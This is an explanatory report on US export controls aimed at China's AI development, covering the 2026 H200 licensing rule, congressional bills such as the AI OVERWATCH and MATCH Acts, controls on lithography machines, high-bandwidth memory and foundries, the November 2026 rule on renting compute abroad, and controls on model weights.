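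Later that year, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia had to route the Taiwan-made chips through the United States so that the government could collect its share, this time as a 25 percent import tariff. Taxing imports avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, at least in form, although the chips are then exported to China.

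### The January 2026 rule

BIS formalized Trump's decision in a Federal Register rule on January 15, 2026. Officials will consider an application case by case only if the exporter meets a series of conditions. Otherwise, the presumption of denial still applies.

**Performance.** The chip's TPP must be below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well under both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800. BIS's other example, AMD's MI325X, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so BIS seems to have set the limits with that chip in mind. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, exceeds both limits, at about 36,000 and 8,000.

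This was a big change, because the H200 has almost seven times the TPP of the H20, which the government had banned nine months earlier. Its memory is only 20 percent faster, so Chinese companies stood to gain much more in training models than in running them.

**Availability.** The chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Nvidia therefore cannot design a new chip for China that falls just below the limits, as it did with the A800 and the H20.

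The volume of exports to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of what the company has shipped to American customers. BIS's introduction to the rule describes this as a share of shipments, but the binding text counts the chips' combined total processing performance (TPP). The two measures give the same limit for a single chip model, because every unit has the same TPP. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China.

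The cap also blocks chips made only for China, because it limits exports of a chip to half of American purchases, and American companies don't buy these chips. The cap limits China's computing power less than it might seem, because it counts all American purchases since the chip first went on sale. Nvidia could therefore use several years of past sales to justify new exports. But the cap only compares sales of the same chip, and American companies have also bought large numbers of Blackwell chips, which China can't get. Chinese companies could have half as many H200s as American companies and still have far less than half the compute.

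The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise produce equally or more advanced chips for American users.

**Testing.** An independent American laboratory tests each shipment, measuring the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed. The laboratory cannot have a financial stake in any party to the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time for any reason.

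The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons users, and that no such user will get remote access to them. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and customer screening, and list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places, including Belarus and Venezuela. If the buyer rents out computing power, neither the buyer nor its customers may share model weights trained on the chips with anyone not named in the exporter's application, unless BIS approves.

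The conditions on performance and volume are fairly easy to enforce, because American laboratories can test the chips and American companies keep records of their sales. The conditions on customers are much harder to enforce. The exporter gets most of its information from the Chinese buyer, and once the chips are in a data center in China, BIS has few ways to find out who is using them. If Sullivan was right that China has no meaningful separation between its civilian and military sectors, a promise to exclude military users provides little assurance.

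The condition on model weights is also hard to reconcile with many Chinese developers' practice of releasing open-weight models. Read literally, the condition would forbid a company that rents H200s from a Chinese cloud provider from releasing such models. BIS would have trouble proving a violation, though, because nothing in a published model shows which chips trained it.

An application that meets every condition can still be denied. The easier policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for a data center in Malaysia, its supplier still faces a presumption of denial. This restriction makes some sense if the aim is to collect the tariff and test the chips in the United States, but less as a security measure, because American officials could probably inspect a data center in Malaysia more easily than one in Beijing.

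### What Nvidia sold and what Beijing let in

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026.

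On November 17, Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang as interim chief executive a week earlier, told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not say why, or whether Nvidia might start again.

Several events close to Kress's announcement may explain it. Huang, who had lobbied for H200 sales for months, had just resigned. BIS had issued its rule on remote access to chips the day before, and Nvidia created a board committee on national security and export controls the same day. But Beijing's limits on imports may be explanation enough, because they left Nvidia with little reason to send more H200s. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong in November because China had not approved large-scale imports, while several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

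If all 600,000 chips had been part of Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, they would have cost an average of $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200. Most of them must belong to other quarters or to sales that Nvidia had not yet recorded. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, which fits better with the deliveries to the internet companies.

Still, if the figure of 600,000 is even roughly right, it represents about 12 times the computing power that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let India or Poland buy through 2027. The US government had decided to let China have these chips, but the Chinese government kept them out of Chinese data centers.

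AsiaOne reports that Beijing accepted that cost to reduce its dependence on American technology. Chinese analysts said a long halt in shipments could speed up the move to domestic chips, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. One of them, Chen Jing, said chips from Huawei and Cambricon could already handle many of the tasks involved in running existing models.

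A state newspaper has an obvious interest in telling readers that China can manage without Nvidia. The claim is plausible for running models, because a company can often make up for slower chips by using more of them. The analysts were more cautious about training. Xiang Ligang, a telecom industry expert, pointed to the high cost of building large training clusters and expected the gap between the best Chinese and American models to last "for quite some time."

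The policy could change again soon. Tao reports that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said in late November that Washington would tighten its controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. BIS could reverse the January rule or loosen the policy further as quickly as it adopted the rule. Several members of Congress have been trying to stop BIS from being able to loosen it further.

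### Bills on chip sales

Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, wrote the two best-known bills. The first, the GAIN AI Act, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American companies before exporting them to China or other adversaries. It would not have stopped exports once those companies had enough chips.

The Senate passed the bill in 2025, but it did not survive negotiations over that year's defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support. A press release from Senator Jim Banks' office, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), credits the bill with the principles behind the January rule, and the rule's domestic supply condition closely resembles the bill's main idea.

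Banks introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on April 30, 2026, with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) lists four other original sponsors, two from each party. The bill has three main parts:

- It bans exports of the most advanced AI chips to countries of concern for 18 months.
- For less advanced AI chips, it requires the Commerce Department to certify to Congress that a sale will not reduce American supply, break the rules on end users or give unauthorized users remote access. Congress then has 30 days before the department can approve the license.
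- It makes exports to allies faster for trusted American companies.

Banks says the bill writes Trump's existing policy into law, which is largely true for Blackwell chips. Export license applications for these chips already face a presumption of denial, so a ban would change little at first. But the president could no longer offer them to Beijing in a trade negotiation, as he did with the H200, unless Congress agreed.

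The 30-day review probably gives Congress less power than it seems to. Under *INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress generally cannot overturn an agency's decision without passing a law, which the president can veto. Lawmakers could use the 30 days to question officials and embarrass the administration, but they could rarely stop a sale the president wanted.

In July, the Senate Armed Services Committee added the bill and two others to its version of the annual defense bill. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track chips they ship abroad, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Beijing condemned the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Supporters chose the defense bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than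 half a century, so it gives a measure that might fail by itself the best chance of passing.

Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, removed the last obstacle in the negotiations on December 3 by agreeing to include all three. Faisal reports that Huang, testifying before senators that day, now supported the restrictions. Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against Banks's earlier bill.

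A senior House Republican released the text of the defense bill on December 8. It includes versions of all three measures, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and direct the Commerce Department to require licenses for remote access to AI chips. The House could vote as early as that week, but both chambers still had to pass the bill before the president could sign it.

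If the bill becomes law before the end of 2026, its ban would expire in mid-2028. Blackwell chips will be more than three years old by then, and Congress would have to decide whether to extend the ban to their successors. Officials would still decide on H200 sales case by case, as under the January rule, but with congressional oversight.

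## How are chipmaking machines and memory controlled?

Limits on chip sales do not affect the AI chips that China makes for itself. To make them, a Chinese company needs memory fast enough to keep up with the processor and machines that can print very small circuits. It can also design a chip and pay a foreign factory to make it. US rules restrict the memory, the machines and the factories' services. Most of the important suppliers are Dutch, Japanese, South Korean or Taiwanese, so the controls depend heavily on allied governments.

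### Why controls on machines take years to work

A ban on chip sales takes effect with the next shipment, but a ban on sales of chipmaking machines works more slowly because factories keep the machines they already have, which can run for decades. Suppose a Chinese chipmaker had planned to add ten machines a year, each able to make 100,000 AI chips annually. If a ban stopped those purchases and the company found no other supplier, it would make one million fewer chips than planned in the first year, two million fewer in the second and five million fewer in the fifth, for a total of 15 million fewer over five years.

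Rhodium Group estimates that ending H200 sales and enforcing the rules on smuggling and rented compute would double the US lead in 2027, from 6 times China's compute to 12 times. But by 2030, in its estimates, the size of the lead depends mostly on how many chips China can make for itself, which the equipment controls are meant to limit.

BIS first broadly restricted chipmaking machines in October 2022. Its rules focus on factories that make advanced memory, or logic chips (processors) of the 16/14-nanometer generation or newer. An American company may therefore be able to sell a machine to a Chinese factory that makes older chips but not to a more advanced one nearby. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, complained in a press release published by Senate Democrats that Beijing easily gets around such restrictions with front companies.

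### Lithography and the Dutch and Japanese rules

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask to print a circuit onto a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

The previous generation uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, have a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. ASML dominates this market too, although Nikon of Japan also sells immersion machines.

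China cannot buy EUV machines, but its factories have made fairly advanced 7-nanometer chips with immersion DUV machines. They expose the same layer several times to print a finer pattern, which takes longer and ruins more chips. The current dispute between Washington and its allies is therefore mainly about DUV machines.

According to the market research firm TrendForce, the Netherlands prohibits ASML from exporting EUV machines to China and requires licenses for its more advanced immersion machines. Japan has controlled exports of 23 categories of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. They cover etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection as well as lithography, because Japanese companies supply machines for many steps of the process. The Japanese rules do not name China, but they require individual licenses for exports there and offer simpler procedures for exports to friendly countries.

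The United States has sometimes imposed controls before its allies. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) updated its equipment controls and claimed authority over two older ASML immersion machines, the 1970i and 1980i, if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced Chinese factory. The Dutch government began requiring its own licenses for both models in September 2024, so ASML now applies to the Dutch government for export licenses instead of the US government.

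### High-bandwidth memory and the foreign direct product rule

Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory by stacking memory chips and connecting them with thousands of tiny vertical wires. Only three companies make these stacks in large volumes: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. A Chinese company that can make a good processor may still be unable to make a good AI chip because it lacks this memory.

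The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. Its rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), covers any stack that transfers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of its area. A stack of HBM3, a type that Nvidia used in the H20, transfers about 819 gigabytes per second and measures roughly 110 square millimeters, so its rate is about 7.4 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, well over the limit.

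Memory already packaged with a processor falls under the rules for the processor instead. Nvidia could therefore keep selling H20s in China for several months after BIS restricted the memory inside them.

Under the foreign direct product rule, SK Hynix needs a US license to ship a memory stack made in South Korea to Shanghai, even if the stack has no American parts. The rule applies because the stack is on the control list and the factory uses American machines to etch and coat the silicon. BIS can enforce the rule against a Korean company because the company needs American machines, spare parts and software to keep its factories running.

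The December 2024 rule extended the same approach to chipmaking machines built abroad. But BIS exempted machines from the Netherlands, Japan and about 30 other countries, and expected their governments to apply their own controls. South Korea and Taiwan did not get this exemption.

### Why Washington still needs its allies

The United States could end the exemption and claim authority over ASML's machines. ASML would struggle to avoid American technology, since the light source in its EUV machines comes from California. But US officials would need Dutch customs data and company records to learn what ASML was shipping, and a hostile Dutch government could make those hard to get. Smaller toolmakers could also replace their American parts and leave US jurisdiction.

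South Korea and Taiwan have different interests. Samsung and SK Hynix make large amounts of memory in China, and AlgeriaTech's *Beyond EUV* points out that wider equipment controls could threaten those plants. Taiwan is home to TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced processors, so Washington relies on TSMC to turn away banned customers.

The United States and the Netherlands disagree most sharply over servicing machines that Chinese factories already own. Lithography machines need regular repairs, spare parts and software updates. American toolmakers need a license to send parts to China's advanced factories, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors face looser limits.

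A ban on servicing would work faster than a ban on sales, because it could reduce the output of machines already in China. It is hard to predict how much faster, because Chinese engineers could take parts from spare machines and learn to do some repairs themselves. ASML would also be abandoning customers who bought their machines legally, which might make buyers in other countries wonder whether they could lose support too.

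### The foundry rule

Most companies that design advanced chips do not own a factory. They send the design to a foundry, such as TSMC or Samsung, which makes the chip. Another company may then package it, which means enclosing it and connecting it to memory and other chips. A Chinese designer can get advanced chips this way without owning any restricted machines.

This happened on a large scale. In 2024, analysts found a processor made by TSMC inside an AI chip from Huawei, a company that US rules barred from using TSMC. The processor matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, another Chinese company.

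The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. In January 2025, it concluded that this was not enough, because chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits. A customer could order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into something more powerful. Some contracts also barred foundries from examining the customer's design.

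BIS therefore adopted its presumption that logic chips of the 16/14-nanometer generation or newer are controlled AI chips. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains that the foundry must also presume the chip is meant for data centers. Otherwise a customer could claim the exemption for slower chips by saying its chip was for gaming or phones.

Designers that BIS trusts can vouch for their own chips, and its first approved list had 33 companies, including Nvidia and Apple. For other designers' chips, the foundry or one of 24 approved packaging companies can attest that the transistor count is below the 30 billion limit. The limit applies to everything in the package, so a customer can't evade it by splitting a large design into several small chips, as long as the packaging company is honest.

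In November 2026, BIS stopped accepting these attestations for designers with a location or ultimate parent in many countries, including China. It added Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to these countries because of the risk of diversion. The table shows the remaining options.

| Where the designer and its ultimate parent are based | Can BIS treat it as a trusted designer? | Can a transistor count clear its chip? |
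|---|---|---|
| Taiwan and many friendly countries | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | Only if BIS approves it individually | No, since November 2026 |
| China or another arms-embargoed country | No | No, since November 2026 |

A Chinese designer of car chips could previously order a small 7-nanometer chip from TSMC without a license if an approved company packaged it and counted its transistors. TSMC now needs a license to send the designer that chip, even if it is far too weak to train AI.

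*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, describes the target as Chinese-owned shell companies in Southeast Asia that order AI chips from Korean and Taiwanese foundries. But the main users of the attestations had been small designers without approved status, many of which have no ties to China. A startup in Singapore now has to get BIS's approval or wait for a license. Korean companies may lose business as a result, since six of the 24 approved packaging companies, including Samsung, are Korean.

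The November rule also clarified when exporters need a license. The presumption that a chip is controlled matters only if exporting a controlled chip requires one. The AI Diffusion Rule required a license for every country, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. According to Morrison Foerster, it was then unclear which related requirements still applied. The November rule ended the worldwide requirement and specified the countries for which exporters need a license.

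### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act, short for the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, in the House and Senate in April 2026. The April version has four main parts:

- **Review.** Under the amended text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), federal agencies would have 90 days to identify the "chokepoint" machines and the chip factories that warrant controls. They would repeat the review every year for five years.
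- **Bans.** No one could export chokepoint machines, including immersion DUV machines, to any factory in China. Tom's Hardware reports that the bill also imposes restrictions on five Chinese chip companies. An amendment removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching machines, which carve circuits at very low temperatures.
- **Servicing.** The bill would cut off support for machines already in Chinese factories.
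- **Deadline for allies.** The Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers would have 150 days to match the US restrictions. If they did not, according to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, BIS would have to extend US jurisdiction to all of their chipmaking tools built with American technology.

Under the last part, the US would threaten to end the exemption for Dutch and Japanese machines. The 150-day deadline could backfire at first by giving Chinese factories time to stockpile machines and parts.

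A countrywide ban would solve the problem of front companies, since it would no longer matter which Chinese factory ordered a machine. The first draft of the *MATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also said that toolmakers in adversary countries should not benefit from American or allied components. Without such a limit, China could use imported parts to build its own versions of the machines it cannot buy. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Manufacturing Dive that the bill would better preserve American leadership in AI over the long term.

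The MATCH Act would also take decisions away from the president. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that an administration can now change the controls at will, whereas the act would make them almost permanent. This would reassure allies that Washington won't trade the controls away after those allies have given up their own sales. But it would make a mistake in the law hard to correct.

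The Dutch government objects to the limits on both DUV sales and servicing, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and promised to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December. He argued that the bill would harm American interests as well as ASML.

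Faisal reports that China will provide about 20 percent of ASML's revenue in 2026, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. If both figures are right, $9 billion would be nearly all of ASML's revenue from China. The loss could be smaller, because the April bill would not ban sales of ASML's older, non-immersion machines to every Chinese customer.

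The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also warns in *New Momentum, Old Problems* that the bill's breadth and diplomatic approach raise serious questions for European governments. The threat could produce a quick agreement, because ASML depends on American parts. But it could also make allies less willing to share information or adopt new controls later, and BIS needs their help with both.

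The bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in the spring but did not get a floor vote of its own. On December 8, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the bill might be delayed until the next year. The text of the annual defense bill, released the same day, includes a version of the bill, which could therefore still become law in December. That version may differ from the April bill, including on servicing and the deadline for allies.

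## Can computing power rented abroad be controlled?

The controls on chips, memory and chipmaking machines restrict what a Chinese company can buy or make, but until November 2026 they did not stop it from renting computing power. Without bringing any chips into China, a developer in Beijing could sign a contract with a data center in Malaysia, send it data over the internet, train a model on thousands of Nvidia chips and download the finished weights. BIS now requires a license for chips that go to a data center for this purpose. The requirement covers most large rentals in other countries, but not rentals inside the United States.

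### Why renting needed no license

According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion, and reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR. The opinion fit the regulations, which have no general category for services. The stakes were also low in 2009, when hardly anyone trained AI on rented machines.

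BIS did restrict Chinese ownership of advanced chips abroad. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) dates the license requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China to November 2023. A seller needed a license to supply 5,000 H100s (Nvidia's standard AI chip before the H200) to a Chinese company for its own building in Malaysia, but not to supply the same chips to a Malaysian company that rented all of them to the Chinese company.

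Chinese companies made heavy use of this difference. A Wall Street Journal investigation, described in Parekh (2026), *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, found that giant Malaysian data centers had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. Parekh argues that the US government had largely chosen this system, and for good reasons.

### The Remote Access Security Act

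The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export controls had not traditionally applied when foreigners used American software over the internet, so the House thought it needed a new law. The bill would extend export jurisdiction to foreigners' remote access to controlled US technology. BIS could then require a license for that access even if the chips stayed in the United States.

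The Senate had still not passed the bill in early December. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, thought Huang's resignation made this bill or a similar one likely to advance. On December 4, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, still listed it as upcoming.

Controls on computing power rented abroad may come first from the annual defense bill. The text released on December 8 would reportedly have the Commerce Department license remote access to AI chips.

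### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its own rule on November 16 without waiting for Congress. A week earlier, Huang had resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. BIS said that officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

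The rule took effect on November 19. Its main provision requires a company to get a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in Country Group D:5 or Macau, or to their subsidiaries. The requirement also covers servers that contain the chips, and related software and technology. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that something is true or will happen, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by not asking an obvious question.

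Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for a significant amount at 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the total processing performance of all the chips involved. That is about 758 H100s or H200s, which each have a TPP of 15,824. For Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, the limit is about 333 chips, or fewer than five of the 72-chip racks in which Nvidia sells its Blackwell line.

That is tiny compared with the clusters that train frontier models, but still useful. DeepSeek reported that training V3, its main model at the end of 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on a Chinese version of the H100 that calculates at the same speed. The same job would take about five months with 758 H100s. The threshold therefore lets a company train a model that would have been impressive two years ago, but not one that can compete with the best current models.

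A data center operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a large rental among several buildings. The rule adds up the compute in "linked data centers", which are networked to operate as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. A Chinese developer could still rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected companies. That would help little with training a large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and connecting the sites well enough for that could make them count as linked. Renting this way would work much better for running a finished model, since each site can hold its own copy and serve different users.

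The Bureau of Industry and Security's exemption for commercial recommender systems could be hard to check. Chips used to rank videos can be used to train a language model later the same day, and a cloud provider may not be able to see which job a customer is running.

Officials will review applications case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial that applies when a Chinese company wants advanced chips for its own data center in Malaysia. It also lets BIS allow American cloud companies to rent compute to Chinese customers under conditions set by the US government, if the administration decides that Chinese dependence on those companies is useful.

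### Why the rule licenses chips and not rentals

BIS added an end-use control, which requires a license for an item because of what someone will do with it. BIS had long used such controls for goods that might end up in missile programs, and the new one covers chips that might end up serving Chinese AI companies. BIS did not declare that renting out a computer is an export.

Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer sells 2,000 H100s to a data center in Norway. The manufacturer needs a license before shipping if it knows the data center's operator will rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, but not if the operator has only European customers. If the operator signs the Chinese developer a year later, the operator needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export. US export law counts a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the item has not moved.

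The rule also applies when a foreign manufacturer has built a covered American chip into its own server, because BIS did not allow the usual exception for foreign products with little American content.

Data centers that already served Chinese companies were harder to fit into this design because they had received their chips and were not changing how they used them. BIS gave those above the threshold 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions." The wording suggests that the main threat to an operator is losing access to new chips, which would still be serious for a business that has to replace its chips every few years.

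BIS also made claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies had been legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims "contestable". Operators may therefore face legal risk over contracts they signed when BIS's own opinions appeared to allow them.

According to Wiley Rein, BIS narrowed its old position on cloud computing considerably but did not fully overturn it. That reading is more accurate than some press accounts, which describe a different rule. For example, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, reports that BIS now treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export. If that were true, the rule would also cover a Chinese company that logs in to a data center in Texas.

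The rule covers data centers "wherever located", and the list of countries under US arms embargoes applies to where the customer is based. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mistakenly applies the list to where the data centers are. That reading would leave out Malaysia, where the rentals had caused the most concern.

The design leaves two gaps. The first, which Nanos and colleagues point out, is that Chinese companies can still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. BIS can't require an export license for chips that are never exported, so closing this gap would probably take a law like the Remote Access Security Act. The second is that the license requirement depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so an independent company that a Chinese founder sets up in Singapore may fall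 outside it. BIS told sellers and data centers to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control, but these businesses may struggle to learn who really controls a private company.

### The five countries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The second part of the rule requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. BIS chose these countries because it saw "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

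Chips for companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt from this part of the rule if someone reports the shipments. Stan writes that those companies must file monthly reports, but Morrison Foerster says the duty falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips, which may be the American company itself when it is equipping its own data center. The exemption does not cover large rentals to Chinese companies.

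The table shows how the two parts fit together, assuming that the seller knows who its customers are and that those customers are not running recommender systems.

| Data center | Customer | Does the seller need a license? |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian company in Norway | European company | No |
| Norwegian company in Norway | Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s | Yes |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Malaysian company | Yes |
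| American company in Malaysia | Malaysian company | No, if the shipment is reported |
| American company in Malaysia | Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s | Yes |
| American company in Texas | Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s | No |

The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage in the five countries. A Malaysian company has to wait for a license to open a data center for Malaysian hospitals, while Microsoft does not. BIS may find American companies easier to supervise, but a Malaysian official could reasonably see the exemption as protectionism.

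BIS also warned governments that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The five governments therefore have reason to police their data centers, but they could also resent the arrangement, because the data centers had brought them investment and the rentals had been legal under American rules.

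The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide license requirement and several license exceptions. BIS kept an exception that helps companies move controlled items between countries while making chips. It also restored the older license requirements for Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which cover much of the Middle East and Central Asia.

The AI Diffusion Rule's national caps would have left fewer chips for anyone to rent. The November rule sets no limit on how many chips India or Poland can buy, but it depends on sellers and companies that rent out chips knowing their customers. This makes it harder to enforce than the caps, because BIS can count chips more easily than it can trace the owners of a company that rents them.

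### How the industry responded

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's press release *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He said America's most advanced AI chips were not for sale to its "foremost enemy".

Suppliers went further than the rule required. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report that chip sellers had told neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI chips, that they would get no chips if any of their capacity went to Chinese companies. BIS would have allowed a neocloud to rent out several hundred H100s without a license. But the seller cannot monitor the data center after delivery and could be liable if it ignored signs of a larger rental, so refusing the customer is safer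 than estimating the customer's aggregate TPP.

According to Nanos and colleagues, citing the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. Some data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

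AIAIAI.FYI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that customers and suppliers had delayed or canceled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule. Much of that business may only be delayed. Sellers had no licenses for the five countries on the day the requirement began, so some would have had to stop shipping even if BIS later approved every application. It will be clearer after the February deadline how much of the business is permanently lost.

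SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers could respond by training models in China and running them overseas, AIAIAI.FYI reports. This makes sense legally, because a company can split running a model into small rentals more easily than training it. But it would be technically awkward, because it would bring training back to China, and training is the work that Chinese chips do worst.

### Will the customers go to Huawei?

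Patel and colleagues support some restrictions on China but warn that badly designed ones damage American interests. The rule could, for example, push Chinese developers to Huawei, weakening the dependence on American technology that Huang wanted to preserve. Washington would also lose the power to cut off those developers' rented chips in a crisis.

The counterargument is that Huawei cannot make enough chips to supply Chinese developers who can no longer rent computing power abroad. Chinese factories lack the best lithography machines, and the December 2024 controls restrict the high-bandwidth memory that an AI chip needs. If those shortages limit production, extra demand will lengthen the waiting list and raise prices, but it will not lead to many more chips for several years. In the meantime, these developers will have less compute than when they could rent.

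The rental rule probably has little effect on how much Chinese chipmakers invest. It adds to demand for their chips, and higher prices could eventually pay for more factories. But they already had good reason to expand, because Beijing was restricting imports of the H200 to protect their market, which largely guaranteed demand.

The worry about software is better founded. A developer that loses its Nvidia rentals has to rewrite its code for Huawei's chips, even if it can get only a few of them. Most of that work has to be done only once, so afterward the developer has less reason to go back to Nvidia. Denying it compute now is worth this drawback if we expect the next two years of AI development to be decisive, but the case is weaker if we expect the contest to last decades.

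Beijing could also relieve the shortage much faster than Huawei could. The roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly held up in Hong Kong are almost 800 times as many as a data center can rent to Chinese companies without a license. If Beijing responds to the loss of rented compute by letting those chips in, Chinese developers will use American hardware inside China, where US officials can neither inspect it easily nor switch it off.

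## Can an AI model itself be an export?

A foreign company that cannot buy or rent enough chips to train a frontier model may still be able to use an American one. It could obtain the model's private weights, send prompts to a model hosted on the developer's servers, or download weights that the developer has published. US export law applies most clearly to private weights. In June 2026 the Commerce Department claimed that the law also covers foreigners' use of hosted models, but no court appears to have ruled on this. The law generally does not cover published weights, so the government would have to act before a developer releases them.

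### Private weights and control 4E091

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 drew most attention for its national caps on chips, but it also put model weights on the control list, under entry 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security controlled weights because they are the hardest part of a model for a rival to reproduce. Developers often publish a model's architecture (the arrangement of its calculations), or others can work it out, but training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Someone who holds the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily than someone who can only send it prompts.

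The entry covered the private weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at best. If it averages 40 percent of that speed in training, a developer would need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days to reach the threshold. The same work would take more than ten years with 758 H100s, roughly the most that a foreign data center can now rent to Chinese companies without a license.

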